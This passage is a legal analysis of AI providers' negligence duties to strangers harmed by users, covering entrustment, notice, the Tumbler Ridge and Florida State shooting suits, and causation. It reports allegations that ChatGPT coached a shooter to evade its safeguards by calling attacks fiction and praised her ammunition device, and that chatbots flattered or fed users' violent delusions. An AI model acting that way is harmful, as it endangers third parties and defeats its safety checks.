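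USA Taekwondo is a better comparison for an AI provider than a hospital is. A California appeals court found that it had a special relationship with the abusive coach, who had to register with it and whom it could bar from competition, even though it had never treated him or held him in custody. A provider also sets conditions for using its service and can expel people who break them. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that controlling a user's access to software is like controlling a coach's access to young athletes. One difference is that the coach needed the sport's approval to reach his victims, while few people need a chatbot to reach theirs.

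Many users who threaten violence don't name a target. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the county had released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable person. The same reasoning may apply to a user who talks about attacking "a school", but a user who names a former girlfriend and describes following her is much closer to Poddar.

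Lior also doubts that reviewers at an AI company can predict violence when trained therapists find it hard, and expects many false alarms. If 500 of a service's 500 million users were planning an attack, software that caught all 500 and wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand would produce about 500,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Human reviewers could discard most of them, but only by reading many private conversations. A broad duty might lead companies to monitor users more closely, or to stop monitoring them to avoid learning anything that triggers the duty. Lior expects courts to reject the second tactic as wilful blindness.

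### Entrusting a dangerous thing

Negligent entrustment usually involves a car or a gun. Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to a person who supplies a chattel (a movable object) to someone the supplier knows or has reason to know is likely to use it dangerously. In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Florida law would generally have protected a bar from liability for selling the same man more alcohol.

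The doctrine requires only knowledge about the particular user, not a special relationship. A woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco relies on it, arguing that the company had a duty not to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew or should have known were likely to endanger others (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). She says she gave OpenAI her former boyfriend's name, told it he was using ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, and asked it to intervene. She also alleges that OpenAI's software had earlier deactivated his account and that an employee restored it the next day.

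Her first difficulty is that an account may not be a chattel. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually treated software as a service, though the California case cited for this dates from 1984 and concerned the taxation of programs on punch cards. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reads Garcia as accepting that a chatbot may be a product. But that ruling concerned product liability, and a judge could call a chatbot a product for that purpose while doubting that the provider hands it over to the user.

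Negligent entrustment holds suppliers liable because they could have kept a dangerous thing from a dangerous person. A provider has more of that power than a gun shop, which loses control of the gun when the customer leaves, because a provider can withdraw access at any time. The doctrine may therefore apply even though a hosted model never leaves the provider's servers, since one could fairly say that the provider entrusts the model to the user again each time it answers.

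Section 308 of the Restatement avoids the problem because it does not require the defendant to hand over an object. Under that section, it is negligent to let someone use a thing or engage in an activity under one's control if one knows or should know that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. A plaintiff in a case about a hosted model would do well to plead section 308 alongside section 390, since the provider will find its control over the model the hardest fact to deny.

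A judge has already used that control in the woman's case. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports an April 2026 order keeping the man's account closed while the suit continued. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first told of the situation, and the woman sued the next day. The order shows that a provider can easily refuse one user, but the judge didn't decide in that order whether OpenAI had a duty to do so earlier.

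Her other difficulty is that Section 390 covers physical harm, and much of what she describes is damage to her reputation and fear of what he might do. If he had attacked her, the entrustment claim would be considerably stronger.

### Safety policies as promises

A person with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second), someone who takes on a service for another must perform it with reasonable care if they should realise that third persons need it for their protection. A third person can sue only if the carelessness increased the risk, the defendant had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the third person, or someone relied on the defendant to perform the service.

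In late April 2026, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it reports users to the police when their conversations show an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, according to NPR (2026). A future victim could argue that the company had undertaken to report such users. The statement is of little use to the Tumbler Ridge victims because OpenAI published it more than two months after the shooting. They would need to rely on what the company was already promising or doing when it reviewed Van Rootselaar's account.

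Reliance is harder to prove. People shot at a school have almost certainly never read the company's policy, and they would have been in the same danger if the company had promised nothing. The reliance argument is much stronger for someone who reports a threatening user, hears that the company is dealing with it, and therefore doesn't go to the police.

In Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive promised her that the company would remove them. Yahoo allegedly did nothing for about two months. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for content that others supply, barred her claim of negligent undertaking. But it let her sue over the broken promise, which was personal and definite, unlike a policy on a website.

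Another policy objection is that if each safety commitment increased a company's exposure to liability, its lawyers would tell it to promise less. Companies can cut back only so far, however, because California and New York now require developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, as Ramakrishnan notes. California's legislature also stated that collective safety will depend partly on those developers "taking due care". A judge inclined to find a duty might cite that statement, though a developer that publishes a general framework still commits itself to little toward any particular person.

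### Why courts have refused duties to technology firms

On Christmas Eve 2014, a Texas driver who was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, hit the Modisette family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. The family argued that Apple had patented a way to disable the app for drivers and should have installed it. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a California appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty. The court reasoned that the connection between designing a phone and one driver's decision to make a video call was too remote, and that a duty would put a heavy burden on phone makers and people who use their phones responsibly.

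Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019) concerned Wesley Greer, who used an anonymous social network to look for heroin. The site emailed him when someone replied to his post, and he died after buying heroin that contained fentanyl from a dealer he met there. His mother argued that the site should have warned users about the dealer. The federal appeals court held that the site had no special relationship with its users and hadn't created the danger. The court reasoned that the site's recommendations and notifications treated drug posts like any others, and that no website could operate if merely passing on users' messages created a duty.

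In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), two men had used a modelling website to find women to assault, and the company allegedly knew. The appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim, but expressly left open whether the company owed a duty. The ruling is therefore narrower than the law firm WSHB suggests in *Algorithmic Harm and Generative AI Tort Exposure*, which treats the case as a limited exception for a platform with specific knowledge of a danger.

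Dyroff is easy to distinguish from a chatbot case because the site published what its users wrote, while ChatGPT generates its own text. Modisette is more useful to providers because an AI model, like a phone, is a general-purpose tool that most people use harmlessly, and AI companies will often face the family's complaint that Apple had a safeguard and didn't use it. But Apple didn't know which users were making calls while driving, whereas a provider that has flagged an account knows something about the user. Modisette therefore helps providers less against a claim about one flagged user than against a claim about safeguards for all users.

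### How far a provider resembles a bar

The Supreme Court of Canada has explained why bars owe a duty that other hosts don't. In Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), it refused to make the hosts of a private party liable to a teenager whom a drunk guest had paralysed in a crash. The court reasoned that bars can monitor what customers drink, work under close regulation that the public relies on, and profit from each extra drink. A provider of a hosted model can also monitor its customers and usually profits from them, but in the United States it doesn't need a licence.

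| Feature | Bar | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needs one, with rules on whom it may serve | None | None |
| Contact | Staff see the customer | Software receives every message; staff read few | None after release |
| Power to refuse | Any drink | Any reply, or the whole account | Only the original release |
| Effect on judgement | Impairs anyone who drinks enough | Usually none, though some suits allege it | The same |
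| Typical harm | Crashes and fights | From fraud to mass violence | The same |
| Scale | Dozens of customers a night | Up to hundreds of millions of users | Unknown |

In Vesely, the judges could take their standard for bars from a criminal statute that already forbade serving an obviously intoxicated person. No general American statute forbids answering an obviously dangerous user. A California law, which Ramakrishnan cites among the new state laws, does allow suits for certain injuries from companion chatbots, but it mainly protects the chatbots' users.

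When a user already has a plan to cause harm, the provider only adds to his ability to carry it out. This is more like selling him a rifle than serving him a drink, so negligent entrustment is a closer model than dram shop liability for most deliberate misuse, with Soelberg's case as the exception.

Bars cause one familiar kind of harm, so courts can tell them to look for slurred speech and stop serving. Misuse of AI has no single warning sign. A request for malware, a stalker's questions about someone's routine and a teenager's violent fiction look different and call for different responses. A judge who can't describe the precaution a provider should take may hesitate to impose a duty.

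Courts could also decline to recognize a duty because too many people could sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer could foreseeably spread Covid-19 to its workers' families, but held that it owed them no duty, partly because there were so many potential plaintiffs. AI providers will cite Kuciemba, but it will help them less if the plaintiff argues for a duty that covers only users the provider has already identified as dangerous, because that group is small.

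### Open-weight releases

For open-weight models, the case against the developer depends almost entirely on whether the release itself was careless. A developer that can't observe its users seems unlikely to have a special relationship with one of them, or to know enough about one to be liable for entrustment. Section 390 is about supplying a person whom the supplier has reason to distrust, so a plaintiff would need to show more than that publishing a model to the whole world necessarily gives it to criminals. That argument would also treat a hardware shop's ordinary knife sales as negligent entrustment, because some buyers will be murderers.

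That leaves the developer's own act of releasing the model. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is broad enough to cover careless open-weight releases, and sees this as one of its advantages over products liability, which may not apply when nobody sells the model. The strongest case would involve a developer that knew its model could help a novice build a serious weapon, did little testing and published it anyway. The case would be much weaker for an ordinary model that a harasser used to write threatening letters, since the connection between the release and the harm would be at least as remote as in Modisette.

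Unlike a package store clerk, who sees each buyer and can refuse a minor, the developer has no chance to screen the people who get its model, which helps its defense. But it also can't undo a bad release once people have copied the model, whereas a bottle is soon empty and a store that made a bad sale can be more careful the next day. A court might reasonably expect more care before release from a company that will have no control afterwards.

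A company that runs someone else's open-weight model as an online service is in the bar's position, and it may owe a duty to strangers even if the developer doesn't.

### How courts may divide

van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on third-party misuse of AI, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. They have already differed over phones and driving. In Maynard v. Snapchat (2022), a driver had allegedly been travelling at over 100 miles an hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed, and had hit another car, leaving its driver with brain damage. The Georgia Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's duty to design its product with care extends to reasonably foreseeable risks, even when a third person's misuse causes the injury. California's court had refused a similar claim against Apple four years earlier, although the Snapchat feature arguably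 encouraged speeding in a way FaceTime didn't.

A Georgia judge would therefore have a fairly direct reason to let a stranger sue over a model's design. In California, I expect a plaintiff would do best by showing that the model's replies advanced the attack, and worst by relying only on the provider's failure to call the police. Florida's zone-of-risk test, from the buried-cable case, favors plaintiffs, but judges there may also consider how little state law requires of bars.

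A British Columbia judge would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether OpenAI's relationship with the victims was close enough, and then whether policy reasons weighed against a duty. Childs suggests that OpenAI's ability to monitor the user and its profit from the user would help the victims, while the absence of a licensing system would help OpenAI.

If Corley sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, she may never decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. The first American ruling on the question could then come in the Florida State suit, where OpenAI has also denied any duty to warn, according to Law360.

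## What counts as notice

The arguments for a duty to strangers are strongest when the provider already knew a particular user was dangerous. A plaintiff who relies on them must prove what the provider knew and when. Most of the evidence is in the user's messages, which a provider can hold for months before any employee reads one.

A defendant has actual notice of a person or danger if it knew about them, and constructive notice if it would have known had it taken reasonable care. The dram shop test of visible intoxication falls between the two, because the signs must have been visible to the server, but the victim doesn't have to prove that the server concluded the patron was drunk.

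### Knowing, and having reason to know

Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts divides constructive notice further. A person has "reason to know" a fact if they hold information from which a reasonable person would infer it. A person "should know" a fact if reasonable care toward others would have led them to find it out. The "reason to know" standard doesn't require a person to investigate.

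The two entrustment theories require different levels of notice. Section 390 requires at least reason to know, so the plaintiff must show that the provider already held the warning. Section 308 extends to a defendant who should know, which leaves room to argue that the provider ought to have searched. The drafters had no reason in 1965 to consider whether a company "holds" information that sits unread on its servers.

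Courts generally treat what an employee learns as the employer's knowledge if it matters to the employee's job. Reading flagged chats is a safety reviewer's job, so a court would probably attribute what a reviewer learned to the company, even if the reviewer told nobody. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so this rule doesn't make a program's output its owner's knowledge.

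### From general awareness to a closed account

A provider can learn about a dangerous user by degrees, and each degree has a rough equivalent in a bar.

| What the provider has | Equivalent in a bar | Likely notice about this user |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge that some users plan crimes | Knowing that some customers drive home drunk | None |
| An automated flag that nobody has read | A stumbling customer on a camera nobody is watching | Constructive, if reasonable care called for a prompt look |
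| A reviewer's reading of the chats | A server watching the customer stumble | Actual notice of the messages, and reason to know of any danger they make plain |
| A staff recommendation to call the police | A server telling the manager that the customer can't drive | Actual notice of the danger |
| A closed account that the user replaces | A customer the bar threw out, back through another door | Actual notice about the person, but only constructive notice about the new account unless the company connects the two |

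General knowledge has done little to help plaintiffs who blame a company for one customer's crime. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued three social media companies that had allegedly known for years that the group used their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that this awareness did not mean they had knowingly helped with the attack. The ruling doesn't control negligence suits, because the claim was for aiding terrorism under a federal statute that requires more than carelessness. General knowledge is more useful to a plaintiff who challenges the safeguards for all users, since a company that expects would-be poisoners can reasonably train its model to refuse them.

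It is harder to say whether an automated flag counts as notice. In Ortega v. Kmart (2001), a shopper slipped on spilled milk, and nobody could say how long it had been on the floor. The California Supreme Court held that if a store hasn't inspected an aisle within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that the hazard was there long enough for staff to find it. By the same reasoning, a flag for mass violence left unreviewed for six weeks might be good evidence that the provider should have known of the danger, while an hour's wait in the review queue would prove little. Much would also depend on the flags' accuracy, because if nearly all are false alarms, one unread flag is weak evidence about its user.

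A provider that makes its flagging software less sensitive will receive fewer flags and learn less. The warning in Stewart v. Pettie about bars that keep their staff from noticing drunkenness would apply fairly directly.

Once a reviewer has read the conversation, the company has actual notice of what it contains. The reviewer may still misjudge it, as a bartender may mistake a drunk man for a tired one. The plaintiff can then argue that the company had reason to know of the danger, because a reasonable person reading the same messages would have seen it. The company will answer that people write violent fiction, vent and make bad jokes, and that the messages look worse after an attack than they did before.

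A staff recommendation to call the police rebuts most of that answer. Managers may have good reasons to overrule the recommendation, but the dispute is then about breach rather than notice. The California Supreme Court decided two cases with similar facts in 2005. In Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill, a guard realised that a fight was coming and told a customer to leave, but didn't walk him to the car park, where a group of men beat him. The court held that the bar owed him a duty to take fairly simple steps against an attack its guard saw coming. In Morris v. De La Torre, it held that a restaurant had to respond to a violent attack on its premises, and that a jury could expect its staff to call 911.

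Both victims had a special relationship with the business because they were on its property. Victims of a chatbot user usually have no such relationship with the provider. The cases are therefore better evidence of what a business with notice must do once it has a duty than of whether the duty exists. They suggest that a phone call is among the least judges will expect from a business that knows of a specific danger.

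A closed account is good evidence that the company looked at the user, but it doesn't show what the company concluded. Providers close accounts for spam and fraud as well as for threats, and a user can break a rule against violent content without being dangerous. If the user comes back, notice depends on whether the company could have recognised them. This is easy if they use the same phone number or payment card, but with a new email address and a free account they may look like any other new user.

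### Tumbler Ridge

The litigation over the Tumbler Ridge shooting involves all of these stages. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and the company sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to refer her to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described this process in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, two weeks after the attack. Some of her posts described scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026).

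The two sides disagree about what happened next. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Bond reports that the suits filed in September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled such recommendations, and that the company put its image ahead of safety. OpenAI denies this but accepts that it closed the account and did not tell the police.

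Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system that looks for people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activity, but it did not catch her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then reported it to the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself.

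By OpenAI's own account, people at the company read the flagged material eight months before the attack, so it would be hard for the company to argue that it lacked actual notice of the messages. Its defence is that they fell short of its standard for calling the police. If the plaintiffs prove the recommendation, they will also have shown that the company's own staff recognised a danger, but even without that proof they can argue that any careful reader would have recognised one.

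The case on the second account is weaker because nobody at OpenAI appears to have connected it with Van Rootselaar before the attack. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI expected some banned users to return, since it built a system to catch them, and that it should have taken more care with someone it had banned for violent content. To assess that argument, a court would need to know how much the two accounts had in common.

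### The "credible and imminent" threshold

O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police referral. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard slightly differently, as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The two versions could lead to different decisions in the same case, because a user may be a serious risk without having described a plan, and a reviewer looking for a plan would miss that user.

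Neither version is a legal test. A company's internal policy is evidence of what it thought reasonable, but a court decides what reasonable care required. A bar could not defend itself by showing that it followed its own lax rule on when to stop serving customers. Still, OpenAI's standard is similar to the one California applies to therapists. Under a statute dating from 1985, they can be liable for damages for a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated to them a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

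Imminence is the hardest part of the standard to apply to these facts. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, which supports OpenAI's judgement that nothing was about to happen in June. But a seller who knows that a customer is dangerous can usually be liable without knowing when the customer will do harm. Section 390, for example, covers supplying a thing to someone who is likely to use it dangerously, and doesn't require that they do so soon. A plaintiff who argues that OpenAI should have refused to serve Van Rootselaar therefore has less to prove about timing than one who argues that it should have called the police.

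OpenAI has since changed the standard. O'Leary says the company consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be close to violence without discussing a target, means or time in ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

That admission may help the plaintiffs more than it seems to. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but it doesn't cover improvements made before the injury. O'Leary dated the expert consultation to "several months" before the letter, which came sixteen days after the shooting. If the company had adopted the new criteria by early February, it was already applying a test that the closed account would have met, and the plaintiffs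 can ask why nobody rechecked the account.

Solomon asked for such a check afterwards. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March that the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. Reviewing every flag would be a large job, but reviewing only the accounts that staff had wanted to report would be a small one, and a court weighing the burden of a precaution would take that into account.

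Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, as The Canadian Press recalled in December. The letter's legal effect depends partly on where the cases are heard. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents a court from treating an apology as an admission of fault, even when its words imply one. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in the California court, have no equivalent.

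Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. This objection has some force against a standard that would require companies to report every violent conversation, since most of the people reported would have done nothing wrong, but it is weaker when trained reviewers have already recommended a referral.

### The suits and the motions

McIntyre counted 41 suits over the shooting in the federal court in San Francisco as of mid-November 2026, including claims by the local school district and the provincial government. The province's suit belongs with the public nuisance claims. The private plaintiffs are survivors, witnesses and the families of the dead, and their central claim is negligence. They allege that OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar to the police, and also complain about how ChatGPT answered her.

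OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It argued that the province has an interest in the shooting, that the witnesses and records are there, and that a local court could more easily compel evidence, according to Weichel.

The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. If notice is the main issue, this is a good answer, because the reviewers' messages to one another matter more to the case than anything the police found in Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs also argued that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death would let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

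On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Corley to throw out all 41 suits on the merits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police and, separately, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. In a filing of 29 October, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had relied on the Tarasoff rule about therapists, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers responded that neither the company, Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

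OpenAI reads the statute correctly, but judges created the Tarasoff rule and can extend it to other relationships. Stacey's comparison could hurt the plaintiffs, though. If Corley accepted it, she might also apply the limit on therapists' duty, and the plaintiffs would then have to show that Van Rootselaar had communicated a serious threat against people OpenAI could have identified. Under ordinary negligence, they would only need to show that a reasonable company would have recognised the danger.

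The chat logs were the subject of a separate fight. OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed, and on 3 December Corley ruled that it had not given specific and compelling reasons to outweigh the public's right of access. She found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations. The Canadian Press described how she dealt with the company's other arguments:

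- *The police investigation.* Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.
- *Privacy.* OpenAI referred only vaguely to British Columbia's privacy law, and no person or body there had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month.
- *The Stored Communications Act.* OpenAI had not shown that this federal statute, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

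Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked to keep out of public view. The parties have 14 days to propose how to file those under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because ChatGPT's replies to such prompts are part of the dispute.

The logs will show what Van Rootselaar typed and what ChatGPT answered, so readers can judge how plain the danger was. They won't show what the reviewers wrote or who decided against calling the police. Those records would normally come out in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, if the cases survive the motions to dismiss. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also been seeking documents about the shooting. OpenAI has asked a court in the province to review the commissioner's order, according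 to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It can't make quite the same claim about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because its staff had read the shooter's chats.

Three private suits over the Florida shooting are before a federal court in the state, and OpenAI has asked it to dismiss them all. One plaintiff is a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Reese Gourley, a student the gunman wounded, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 and wants punitive damages (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT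 helped plan fatal campus attack*). Punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim, usually require something close to conscious disregard of a danger, so a claim for them needs stronger proof of notice than a claim for compensation.

OpenAI also argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. This is partly an argument about notice. Suppose a user asks when a campus building is busiest and, an hour later, how to load a particular shotgun. Thousands of people ask one of those questions innocently, but someone who asks both in one evening is more worrying. The provider's server holds both messages, though no employee has seen either.

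"Could not have known" can therefore mean that nobody at OpenAI read the chats, or that nothing in them would have alarmed a careful reader. The first defeats only a claim of actual notice, so OpenAI needs the second to defeat a claim that it should have known. A judge can't easily accept the second on a motion to dismiss if the complaint quotes messages that look alarming when read together. The plaintiffs will still need to persuade the court that a provider must look for such patterns. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs don't have to do this for the account OpenAI reviewed.

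The Florida shooting may also matter to the Tumbler Ridge cases, because courts commonly treat earlier similar crimes as evidence that a later one was foreseeable. The shooting took place about two months before OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account. If the company knew by June 2025 that the Florida gunman had used ChatGPT, its reviewers had a recent example of what a user with violent fantasies might do.

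### What the provider knew about the model

Notice can also concern the product. A plaintiff who blames ChatGPT's replies has to show that OpenAI should have expected its model to answer that way, and a provider may respond that it didn't write the replies and can't predict them.

Sometimes a defendant can fairly say that it could not have foreseen the harm. In *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo imagined a hybrid car that learns to save fuel by starting the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine overnight in a closed garage to charge itself, and the fumes kill the household. The designers had tested for crashes and never thought of carbon monoxide. A court might well find that they could not have foreseen the deaths.

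The behaviour alleged in the Tumbler Ridge suits is more familiar. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested how to improve it. Users had been evading chatbots' refusals with invented stories since soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and companies test for it. Flattery was also a known problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please, and acknowledged the following month that the problem included fuelling users' anger and urging impulsive actions.

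A plaintiff does not have to show that OpenAI expected those exact words. A company that knows its model tends to praise whatever a user is doing can foresee that the model will sometimes praise a weapon. OpenAI can reply that it withdrew the faulty update, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the tendency persisted in the version Van Rootselaar used. When the logs are released also matters, because dated conversations can be matched to model versions.

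This kind of notice doesn't depend on any one user having been flagged, so it helps plaintiffs in cases like the Florida ones, where OpenAI says it knew nothing about the gunman's plans. It would support a claim that the model was badly designed or tested, but not a claim that the company should have closed an account or called the police.

Notice of how a model behaves is nearly the only kind a plaintiff can use against the developer of an open-weight model. Before release, the developer can learn how the model behaves by testing it, and a court could hold the developer responsible for what reasonable tests would have revealed. After release, a victim's report about a dangerous user helps a future plaintiff much more if it went to a company that hosts the model and can close the user's account than if it went to the developer.

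## Proving that the provider caused the harm

A stranger injured by a user must prove that the provider's carelessness caused the injury, even if the provider owed the stranger a duty and ignored a clear warning about the user. The carelessness must be a cause in fact, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it (the but-for test), and also a proximate cause. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it normally isn't one if the same harm would have happened anyway.

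Ramakrishnan points out that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. A poisoning victim therefore can't win just by showing that the poisoner used a chatbot. The victim must show that the poisoning wouldn't have happened if the provider had taken the precaution it skipped. If that precaution was a safety test, this means showing that the test would have revealed the problem and that the provider would then have fixed it or delayed the release.

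Victims are likely to argue that the model taught the user something, that it strengthened the user's intent, or that the company's silence let the attack happen, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Teaching the user something

The chat log is the obvious first piece of evidence, because it may contain a step that the user later followed in the attack. The victim also needs evidence of what the user could have done without the model, such as the user's schooling, search history and earlier failed attempts.

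Providers will often reply that the user could have found the same information by searching. This is a good answer for a single fact, such as whether a common garden plant is poisonous, but a weaker one when the model gathered scattered facts, adapted them to the user's situation and corrected mistakes. The but-for test concerns what this user would have done without the model, and some people give up on a plan that takes weeks of reading.

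Safety researchers call the capability that a model adds "uplift", and developers measure it by giving one group of people a search engine and another group the model as well. Suppose that 10% of the first group complete a dangerous task and 40% of the second group do. Of every 40 people who succeed with the model, about 10 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that a successful attacker needed the model is 30 in 40, or 75%. If 30% succeed with search alone, the chance falls to 10 in 40, or 25%. Based on these averages alone, a model has to more than double the success rate before it is more likely than not that the attacker needed it. Evidence about the particular attacker could raise or lower that probability.

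A provider may argue that the user could have gotten the same help elsewhere. The victim will find this harder to answer if the alternative is a rival model rather than a search engine, because a rival model can offer the same tutoring, and a user who is refused can switch services in a minute. Bars could make a similar argument, because a drunk customer can often walk to another bar. In Rappaport, where several taverns had allegedly served the same teenager, the New Jersey court required only that a tavern's service be a substantial factor in the death. Judges may be reluctant to let each AI provider escape liability by pointing to its competitors' carelessness. But the provider's argument is much stronger if a rival would have answered without being careless.

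If the attacker used an open-weight model, the victim may be unable to prove which model it was, whereas a hosted model leaves logs. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release open weights, the riskier option. Police sometimes recover the model from the attacker's computer, but a careful criminal will delete it.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) suggests market-share liability for cases where nobody can identify the company responsible. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1980 for DES, a pregnancy drug that many manufacturers had sold in the same form, and made each pay according to its share of sales. Courts have rarely extended it, partly because it suits interchangeable products. AI models differ a good deal in the information they contain and the requests they refuse, and it's hard to calculate market share for models whose files people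 copy freely.

### Strengthening the intent

A model can also contribute to a crime without teaching the user anything. Krook describes an English example in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He later entered royal grounds with a crossbow. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

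A civil plaintiff would also need to prove that the chatbot's encouragement made a difference. Chail was mentally ill and, by Krook's account, already intent on the attack when he described it to the chatbot, so he might have gone ahead without any encouragement. English criminal law doesn't require proof that the encouragement affected what the person did. Krook cites a ruling that someone who answers "oh goody" on hearing of a planned murder has encouraged it enough to be guilty.

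The two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, mainly concern what he came to believe. The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg there were computer chips in his brain and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. It also alleges that the murder-suicide would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with the chatbot, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

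Dated messages could show whether Soelberg suspected his mother before ChatGPT discussed her, and whether he grew more certain after it agreed with him. Relatives and doctors could describe what he was like before he began using it. The complaint mentions a divorce in 2018 and alcohol abuse. Ramakrishnan notes that when OpenAI was sued over a teenager's suicide, it responded that the boy was already mentally ill. It may say the same about Soelberg. Illness alone isn't a complete defence, because a defendant's carelessness doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. A jury could find both that Soelberg was already paranoid and that he would not have become violent without ChatGPT's replies.

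The two deaths may also have different causes. In the April ruling that let the federal suit continue, Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury might find that ChatGPT's replies drove Soelberg to attack his mother, but that he killed himself because of what he had done.

James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 5 November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He makes claims about both intent and knowledge. The complaint lists nine causes of action (Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'*, 2026). According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that the chatbot fuelled his wife's delusions about him and then produced a "personalized plan".

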